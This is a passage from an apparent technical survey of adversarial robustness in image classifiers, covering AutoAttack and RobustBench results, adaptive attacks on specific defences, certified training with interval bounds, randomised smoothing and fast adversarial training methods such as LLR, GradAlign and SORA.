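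The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary into a target class, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits directly, so it can succeed even when a loss function masks them. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can defeat networks whose gradients are useless. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

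Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences show how much the attacks differ. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for the third and fifth networks, where it is 0.031 (about 7.9/255). Each figure is the network's accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
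| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. The network with the vanishing gradients was trained with neural level sets, a method for shaping the decision boundary. The cross-entropy attack lowers its accuracy by less than two points, while the DLR attack halves it. For bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs labels as well as images, accuracy under the combined attacks is nearly two points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. On the k-winners-take-all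 network, FAB fails completely and Square Attack does best.

Jacobian regularisation trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images. Its inventors reported 15.5% robust accuracy. APGD, a better-tuned version of the usual attack, lowers that to 2.06% even with plain cross-entropy loss, so it would have been enough to show that the reported figure was too high. The April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists the network's robust accuracy as 0.26%.

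Across all 49 networks, APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It never fell more than 12 points short of the best single attack, while APGD with cross-entropy fell short by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. AutoAttack lowered the published figure for every network except that of Qin and colleagues. They had reported 52.81% after 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, and AutoAttack gave 52.84% with far less computation.

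### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. The main leaderboards limit ℓ∞ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 4/255 for ImageNet. The CIFAR ℓ2 tests use a limit of 0.5.

The maintainers accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions, each of which excludes a common cause of failed attacks:

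1. Its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero.
2. It gives the same output each time it receives the same input.
3. It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

The leaderboard's maintainers concede that randomness can help, but it also makes gradient estimates noisy, and no standard test handles it well. Entrants must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard lists temporary entries without weights as unverified.

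AutoAttack may still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets these conditions, so it checks for the second sign of masking. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, the program warns that the result may be unreliable. Anyone may then submit a stronger attack, and a separate column of the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy reported. For most entries in the April 2026 copy, this column agrees with AutoAttack to within a tenth of a point. That may be because AutoAttack found nearly all the perturbations that fool the network, or because nobody has tried another attack.

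### Attacks written for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from recent conference papers and defeated all of them. Nearly all of those papers already included a test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to break that particular defence. Many, however, reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and the team concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Still, the team's successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques.

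One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which replaces ReLU with a function that passes only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version they tested kept a tenth of the outputs. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are among the largest, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. k-WTA's inventors intended this effect, and they claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 that combined k-WTA with adversarial training.

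Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and adversarial examples seemed to appear by chance. They then ran an attack of 100 steps, each of which followed the average gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. Averaging smoothed out the jumps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. The attack computes about two million gradients per image, far too many for a general-purpose test. Under it, the network kept almost none of the robustness that adversarial training normally gives, so adding k-WTA had made the network less robust.

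RobustBench tested a different k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121 that the inventors had claimed was 52.4% accurate under attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop beyond what the gradient attacks had achieved. The maintainers added the alarm because of this case. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

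Another of the 13 defences was designed to detect attacked images by adding random noise and measuring how the logits changed. It relied on two properties of standard attacks. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, and attacks that seek the smallest change stop right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the decision. The inventors claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues made PGD match the logits of an ordinary image from another class, so that the network's confidence was no longer unusual. The detector then caught 17% of attacks in one configuration and 10% in another. After they averaged this objective over random noise, it caught none, and every attack still fooled the classifier.

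A defence can also fail when an attacker ignores it and targets the underlying network. One RobustBench entry adds a neural ODE block, a layer that solves a differential equation, to an existing adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, almost five points higher than the original network's. Adversarial examples computed on the original network reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56% under AutoAttack.

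### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is a recent case in which the usual warning signs were missing. The method adds an operator in front of a network's activation functions after adversarial training. For each channel (one of the feature maps a layer produces), it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operator then replaces any value within α·σ of the mean with the mean. If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.2, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

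They applied this to the top CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record. However, the operator's output is constant inside the band around the mean, so its gradient there is zero. They acknowledge this gradient masking and offer two tests on a ResNet-18 as evidence of a real gain. Accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α set to 0.2. Under an adaptive attack that avoided disturbing the values inside the band, accuracy was 53.56%, compared with 51.56% without the operator.

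Neither test was strong enough. Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks on this network, with or without the operator, so a gain against it is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. From its description, the adaptive attack still appears to have taken its gradients through the operator, so the zeros would have remained. Checking for signs of masking did not help either. On the same ResNet-18 with the operator, robust accuracy fell steadily from 80.97% at a budget of 1/255 to 13.41% at 16/255, as it does for a network without masking. The leaderboard shows no warning for either of the MeanSparse entries near its top.

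The attack that worked was APGD with BPDA, which treats the operator as a smooth function when computing gradients. RobustBench reports the results for both networks.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The gains disappear, and both networks end up slightly worse than without the operator. BPDA had been public for six years when the MeanSparse paper appeared, so someone only had to notice which component needed it.

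*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto gold standard, but presents a separate attack for defences that add extra output classes to absorb attacked images. A new defence with an unusual component still needs an attack written for that component before its robust accuracy means much. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

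### Proof by intervals

Unlike an attack, a certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a proof method may fail on an image that is robust. Exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size, so practical ones compute bounds on the network's outputs that are guaranteed to be wide enough to cover every allowed change.

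Interval bound propagation is the simplest of these. Each pixel value may lie anywhere within the budget, so it becomes an interval, and the method works out layer by layer which interval each neuron's output must lie in. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1), no bias, and two inputs x_1 and x_2, each in [0.4, 0.6]. Its output a = 2x_1 − x_2 is smallest when the first input is low and the second high, and largest the other way round:

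lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2
highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8

The output lies in [0.2, 0.8]. ReLU leaves this interval unchanged because the whole interval is positive. For a single first-layer neuron, the result is exact.

The bounds loosen when a later layer combines neurons that share inputs. Let a second neuron compute b = 2x_1 − 2x_2 from the same two inputs. It lies in [−0.4, 0.4], or [0, 0.4] after ReLU. Suppose the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, and the network's decision is correct as long as the difference is positive. The intervals give

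lowest difference: 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2,

so the proof fails. But a reaches 0.2 only when x_1 is 0.4 and x_2 is 0.6, while b reaches 0.4 only when x_1 is 0.6 and x_2 is 0.4. No image has both. The difference never actually falls below 0.2, and the decision is safe. Interval propagation forgets which inputs produced each extreme, and the errors accumulate over the layers.

Tighter methods keep track of the inputs. CROWN, one such method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For b between −0.4 and 0.4, the output of ReLU is never above the line 0.5b + 0.2. The difference is therefore at least

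a − (0.5b + 0.2) = (2x_1 − x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) − 0.2 = x_1 − 0.2.

The terms in x_2 cancel. Since x_1 is at least 0.4, the difference is at least 0.2. This bound proves the decision safe, and in this case it is also the exact minimum. The method needs more computation because it carries formulas back through the network instead of carrying pairs of numbers forward.

### Training on the bounds

These bounds are usually too loose to certify much about a network trained without them, so certified training makes them part of the loss. For each image, the trainer computes an interval for every logit, then takes the lower end for the correct class and the upper end for every wrong class. These are the worst logits the bounds allow, and the loss is the cross-entropy computed from them. If the correct class still has the highest value, the image has a certificate.

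The loss computed by interval propagation, unlike the loss PGD reaches, is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so training to reduce it lowers a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. Interval propagation takes only about as much computation as two forward passes, so each update also takes much less computation than with a ten-step attack.

The intervals in an untrained network are very wide, so trainers usually start with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it gradually. CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) stabilises early training by computing intervals for the hidden layers and using the tighter CROWN bounds for the final logits.

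The resulting network is easy to prove things about but less accurate, because keeping the intervals narrow requires it to avoid the large weights and delicate cancellations that ordinary networks use to tell classes apart. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the following figures for the CROWN-IBP network, the only entry with a stated certificate, and for two adversarially trained networks.

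| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, five layers | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| Leading entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

The robust accuracy of the CROWN-IBP network is known almost exactly. Of 10,000 test images, the proof covers 3,224 and the network still classifies 3,264 correctly under AutoAttack, so only 40 are undecided. No future attack can push its accuracy below 32.24% at this perturbation budget. The leading entry has twice the clean accuracy and more than twice the robust accuracy under attack, but a better attack could lower its robust accuracy because no proof sets a lower limit.

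The comparison overstates how much is lost by requiring proof, because the CROWN-IBP network dates from 2020, is far smaller, and had no extra training data. Croce and colleagues chose to measure only upper bounds, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to how much certified training has improved since then.

On easier data, the loss of accuracy can be small. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network has a clean accuracy of 98.38% and a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein attacked it along with eight other MNIST defences, and its accuracy under attack, 93.96%, was the highest of the nine.

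### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains certificates for large networks by treating them as black boxes. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 norm below

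R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula follows from how much a shift can change an average over noise. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The leading class loses the most probability when the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. In that case, its probability falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. At r = 0.64 the shift is 1.28 standard deviations, and the two classes tie at one half.

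Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same label. If the tester sets p_B to the remainder, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. A larger σ raises this maximum but makes the images harder to recognise, and at 0.5 the noise already has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range.

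The guarantee is in ℓ2, and it implies only a small guarantee in ℓ∞. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, so the radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 2.9/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, the network would have to give about 99.975% of the noisy copies the same label.

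## Cutting the cost of training without losing robustness

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer PGD steps. Qin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training a WRN-28-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps per update. They tested each network with an attack that targets every wrong class in turn, using 200 steps and 20 random starts. Networks trained with one or two steps had about 84% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. Four steps gave 45.91% robust accuracy, and sixteen gave 46.14% with more than three times the computation.

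Two steps can be enough, though. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with two PGD steps at the same budget, and its robust accuracy was 48.43% under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. Their test was weaker, but that accounts for far less than 48 points. They credit a learning rate schedule that works a little like early stopping, and plain sign steps of half the budget, where Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to set the steps. The recipe is unreliable at 16/255, where robust accuracy averaged 9.92% over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points.

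### Measuring how far the loss bends

A network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss by making the attack fail. One way this happens is gradient masking, in which the loss curves so sharply around each image that the gradient points in a useless direction.

Qin and colleagues measured this bending. Write L(x) for the loss on an image x at the current weights, leaving out the label. The gradient predicts that a change δ will alter the loss by δ·∇L(x), and the error of that prediction is

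g(δ; x) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |.

The local linearity measure is the largest error anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) g(δ; x).

γ is zero if the loss is exactly linear inside the ball. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it was of the order of 10 when training used one or two steps and of the order of 0.1 when training used four or more.

The measure also limits how much an attacker can change the loss. For every δ within the budget,

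|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The proof takes two lines. Add and subtract the gradient's prediction, then use the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·∇L(x) + [ L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) ]

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + g(δ; x) ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Suppose an image has one pixel, and the loss there has slope 2 and curvature 10, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + 2δ + 5δ². The linear prediction is off by 5δ², which is at most 0.05 when ε = 0.1. At δ = 0.1 the gradient term is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which equals the true rise in loss. At δ = −0.1 the loss falls by 0.15, which is within the bound.

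### Training with the linearity penalty

If both terms on the right are small, no allowed change can raise the loss much. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds them to the ordinary clean loss:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ_LLR·∇L(x)| ]

Here δ_LLR is the change for which the gradient's prediction has the largest error, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Qin and colleagues used λ = 4 and μ = 3 on CIFAR-10, with a weight of 2 on the clean loss. One update goes as follows.

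1. Draw a batch and compute the clean loss L(x) and its input gradient ∇L(x).
2. Draw a random starting change δ within the budget for each image.
3. Take a few projected steps that raise g(δ; x).
4. Put the resulting δ into the objective and update the weights.

The search needs a random start because g and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so a search starting there would never leave the clean image. Each search step takes about as much compute as a PGD step. The weight update takes more than usual because it differentiates through ∇L(x), which is itself a gradient. LLR saves time only because it needs fewer steps. As the loss surface becomes more linear, one gradient approximates the loss over more of the ball, and on a perfectly linear surface a single FGSM step would find the worst perturbation.

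A low training loss doesn't certify that a network is robust, because training only approximately minimises the bound. A short search can miss the largest prediction error and so underestimate γ. The objective also penalises |δ·∇L(x)| only at δ_LLR, but the bound has to hold for every δ, and this term can be as large as ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

The γ penalty can do much of the work without the other one. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues prove that

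|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √( (2 / p_y) · (γ(ε, x) + e) ),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. A two-class example gives the idea. If the correct logit leads by z, the loss is log(1 + exp(−z)). Its slope has size 1 − p_y and its curvature is p_y(1 − p_y), so when the curvature is small and p_y is not, the slope must be small too.

Training a WRN-28-8 with the linearity penalty γ alone and two steps gave a robust accuracy of 44.50% under the strongest attack, compared with 0.0% for ordinary adversarial training with two steps. With one step, the linearity penalty gave only 1.60%. With the full number of steps, adding the gradient term raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and, under a weaker attack, from 41.30% to 47.00% on ImageNet.

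### Results for LLR

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods using the same WRN-40-8 architecture, replacing ReLU with softplus because the theory requires a smooth loss. CURE, in the third row, is a curvature penalty. The maximum perturbation size is 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD with 20 steps | Robust accuracy, untargeted attack with 200 steps | Robust accuracy, every wrong class in turn |
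|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training leads under the two weaker attacks but falls by more than five points under the strongest one, while LLR falls by about two. LLR's lead over TRADES depends on which TRADES network is used for comparison. A larger network released by the inventors of TRADES reached 52.58% in the same test, nearly the same as LLR. This LLR network also took a lot of computation to train, since it used 15 steps per update.

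The saving in computation came on ImageNet, where the researchers trained ResNet-152 networks at 4/255 and tested them on the first 1,000 test images. LLR with two steps reached 47.00% robust and 72.70% clean accuracy, compared with 39.70% and 69.20% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The 7.3-point gap in robust accuracy is too large to attribute to chance on 1,000 images. The researchers used the untargeted attack because the stronger one, which goes through all 1,000 classes, would have taken days on 50 GPUs. The stronger attack probably would not have reversed the order, since it hurt adversarial training more than LLR on CIFAR-10.

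Training for 110 epochs on 128 TPUv3 cores, Google's machine learning chips, took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. This fivefold speed-up may be exaggerated because the adversarial training baseline used a 30-step attack. On CIFAR-10, four steps had done about as well as sixteen, and the paper gives no ImageNet result for adversarial training with so few steps. The paper argues that the longer attack is justified because ImageNet often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking.

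LLR brought no gain at a perturbation size of 16/255. With ten steps, it reached 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained network from earlier work reached 6.3% and 64.1%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this perturbation size is too large. In one of their examples, the attack erased the curb next to a bobsled and added faint objects to the white background, which a person would notice.

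The CIFAR-10 result held up under AutoAttack, with a robust accuracy of 52.84%. The network ranks 69th in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, about 20 percentage points behind the best entries, which use larger networks and much more training data.

### Curvature penalties, free training and one-step training

CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019, starts from the observation that adversarial training flattens the curvature of the loss around each image. It tries to produce the same flattening directly, without training on adversarial examples. The penalty compares the input gradient at the clean image with the one at the FGSM point:

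λ · ‖ ∇L(x + δ_FGSM) − ∇L(x) ‖²

CURE computes one extra gradient at a fixed point, while LLR searches for the worst point. CURE therefore requires less computation, but the loss can curve more at other points. RobustBench lists the original CURE network, a ResNet-18, at 38.50% robust accuracy.

"Free" adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) generates adversarial examples without separate backward passes. It computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. The trainer uses each batch m times in a row, updating the weights and the image perturbation δ together each time. If the trainer also divides the number of epochs by m, the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that each δ comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

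Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to a single step in 2020, but started it from a random point η in the ball:

δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)) )

Π clips the result to the budget, as in PGD, and they recommended a step size α of 1.25 times the budget.

RobustBench lists the original free network, a WRN-34-10, at 41.47% robust accuracy and the original one-step network, a much smaller ResNet-18, at 43.21%. The seven-step network of Mądry and colleagues is hardly better, at 44.04%. A fairer comparison for the one-step network is the ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with a well-tuned PGD recipe, which reached 48.5%.

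### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often goes well for some time and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 gained robustness until about epoch 23. Then, within one epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing the model only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have thought it had improved greatly.

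Robust overfitting leaves a network resistant to PGD on its training images. Catastrophic overfitting destroys that resistance on training and test images alike.

The loss surface changes at the same moment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Its average dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch. After that, the direction FGSM chose was no better than an arbitrary one for the rest of the ball.

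Even a tiny network can fail in this way. The same researchers trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and one filter became a type of edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the failure.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had trained on FGSM steps of 8/255 and tested it with steps of other lengths. A step of 6/255 did little harm, but a step of only 2/255 caused many errors. The network had learned to classify correctly where the training attack always lands, but not at points between there and the clean image. An attack on a collapsed network can even lower the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that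 a few training examples whose loss falls under attack appear before the collapse.

The usual explanation of why random starts help was that they make the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ten-step PGD, forcing every pixel change to be exactly +ε or −ε, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, as good as the 50.48% with unrestricted changes, so variety was not what mattered. They argue instead that a random start makes the change smaller on average. For a step size α, the mean squared change in each pixel value is

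ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.79ε², a typical change of 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. The gradient's prediction is more accurate over this shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start should then work equally well, and it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start. FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. All three runs used early stopping.

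On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a perturbation budget of 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses the network's weights to explain why training does not recover. Chao Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, together with their running average. Over the 100 batches of the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while PGD accuracy fell by more than two thirds. Because the training loss hardly differs between the two ends, its gradient does little to move the weights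 back.

A short attack does not detect the collapse. The accuracy of Pan's failing network rose to 86% under three-step PGD. Anyone training with one-step attacks therefore has to run a longer attack on the validation set at least once per epoch.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measurement into a penalty. GradAlign adds to the FGSM training loss a multiple of

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

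where η is a random point in the ball. Like LLR, it favours a loss that is close to linear, but it requires no search for the worst point. It depends only on the gradients' directions, whereas CURE also penalises their lengths.

The comparison of lower-compute methods used a ResNet-18 trained without early stopping. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, at the same perturbation budget as in training. Each figure is an average of five runs.

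| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with CURE penalty | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
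| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, the two gradient penalties are the only low-compute methods that work reliably, and GradAlign is the better of them. GradAlign is hard to justify at 8/255, where two-step PGD is slightly more robust and needs only one and a half times as many passes as plain FGSM. GradAlign makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM because it also differentiates through a gradient. Its lead over random-start FGSM at 8/255 is also smaller under AutoAttack, at 44.54% against 42.80%.

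Whether a network collapses depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 stayed stable at 2/255 and 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. These were single runs because repeating them would have taken too much compute.

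In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity of the loss might be enough to prevent the collapse, but isn't necessary.

### A one-step version of the linearity penalty

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reuses the prediction error g in a method called SEAT. SEAT computes g at the change found by a single step, rather than searching for the largest value, and adds half of it to the training loss. The attack is designed to raise this penalty as well as the classification loss, which favors changes that both mislead the classifier and make the linear prediction less accurate. SEAT also uses flooding, which replaces the classification loss L with |L − b| + b for a small constant b. Whenever L falls below b, the update raises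 it again, which keeps the network from fitting the training attack too closely.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several attacks, and the two shown here rank the methods differently.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD with 50 steps | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 |
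| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 |

Li and Yu say that SEAT matches ten-step training with 3% of the computation. SEAT is more accurate than TRADES under PGD, but its accuracy falls another five points under AutoAttack, which puts it slightly behind. The 3% figure also comes from comparing 30 epochs of SEAT with 100 epochs of TRADES. Per epoch, SEAT takes 11% of the time. It is still much faster than TRADES, and it is both faster and more robust than GradAlign. However, the multi-step baselines are weak. The tuned ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues reaches 48.5% under AutoAttack, which makes it more robust than every network in the table.

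### Warnings and adaptive steps

Teymourian and colleagues propose an early warning that takes little extra computation and would let a trainer act before the collapse. One-step training already computes an input gradient to make the attack, then backpropagates through the attacked image to update the weights. Extending that second pass by one layer also gives the input gradient at the attacked image. They call the cosine between the two gradients PertAlign. In an FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

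Their training method, SORA, uses the same gradients to set the length of the step. Let g₀ be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g₁ the gradient at the attacked image. Along the direction p, the slope of the loss is p·g₀ = ‖g₀‖₁ at the start and p·g₁ at the end. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio between the end slope and the start slope, and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

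α* = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed limit,

where α₀ is a base step size. If the slope halves over a base step, v is 0.5, and a straight-line extrapolation has the slope reach zero, and the loss peak, after two such steps. On a linear surface v is 1 and the method uses the limit. When the loss starts to bend, v drops and the steps get shorter, so the attack does not jump over the peak. SORA then draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*, so that the network cannot fit one fixed distance. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented collapse across datasets and networks with a single group of settings, which matters because a search for the right settings can use up the time that fast training saves.

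### Fast methods under equal conditions

Papers on fast training often use different networks, schedules and numbers of epochs. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than 20 methods under the same conditions, with three random seeds each. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after 100 epochs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
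|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 min |

NuAT penalises differences between a batch's clean and attacked logits, and LIET removes label information during training. N-FGSM starts from random noise larger than the perturbation budget and matches GradAlign's robustness in a third of the time. The best one-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training in less than half the time. Pan and Yao say that fast methods can surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 the fast methods beat only a PGD run without weight averaging, which scored 44.33%.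 Pan and Yao helped to invent LIET, though it doesn't come first in this comparison.

ELLE, a more recent linearity penalty, has the lowest average because it is unstable. Its three runs have a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack, which two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. Under PGD with 50 steps, the average was 47.19%, so that attack largely did not reveal the failure.

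A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's robust accuracy was 14.41% and LIET's was 26.64%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* proposes a penalty on training examples whose loss decreases when they are attacked. This gave 47.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points.

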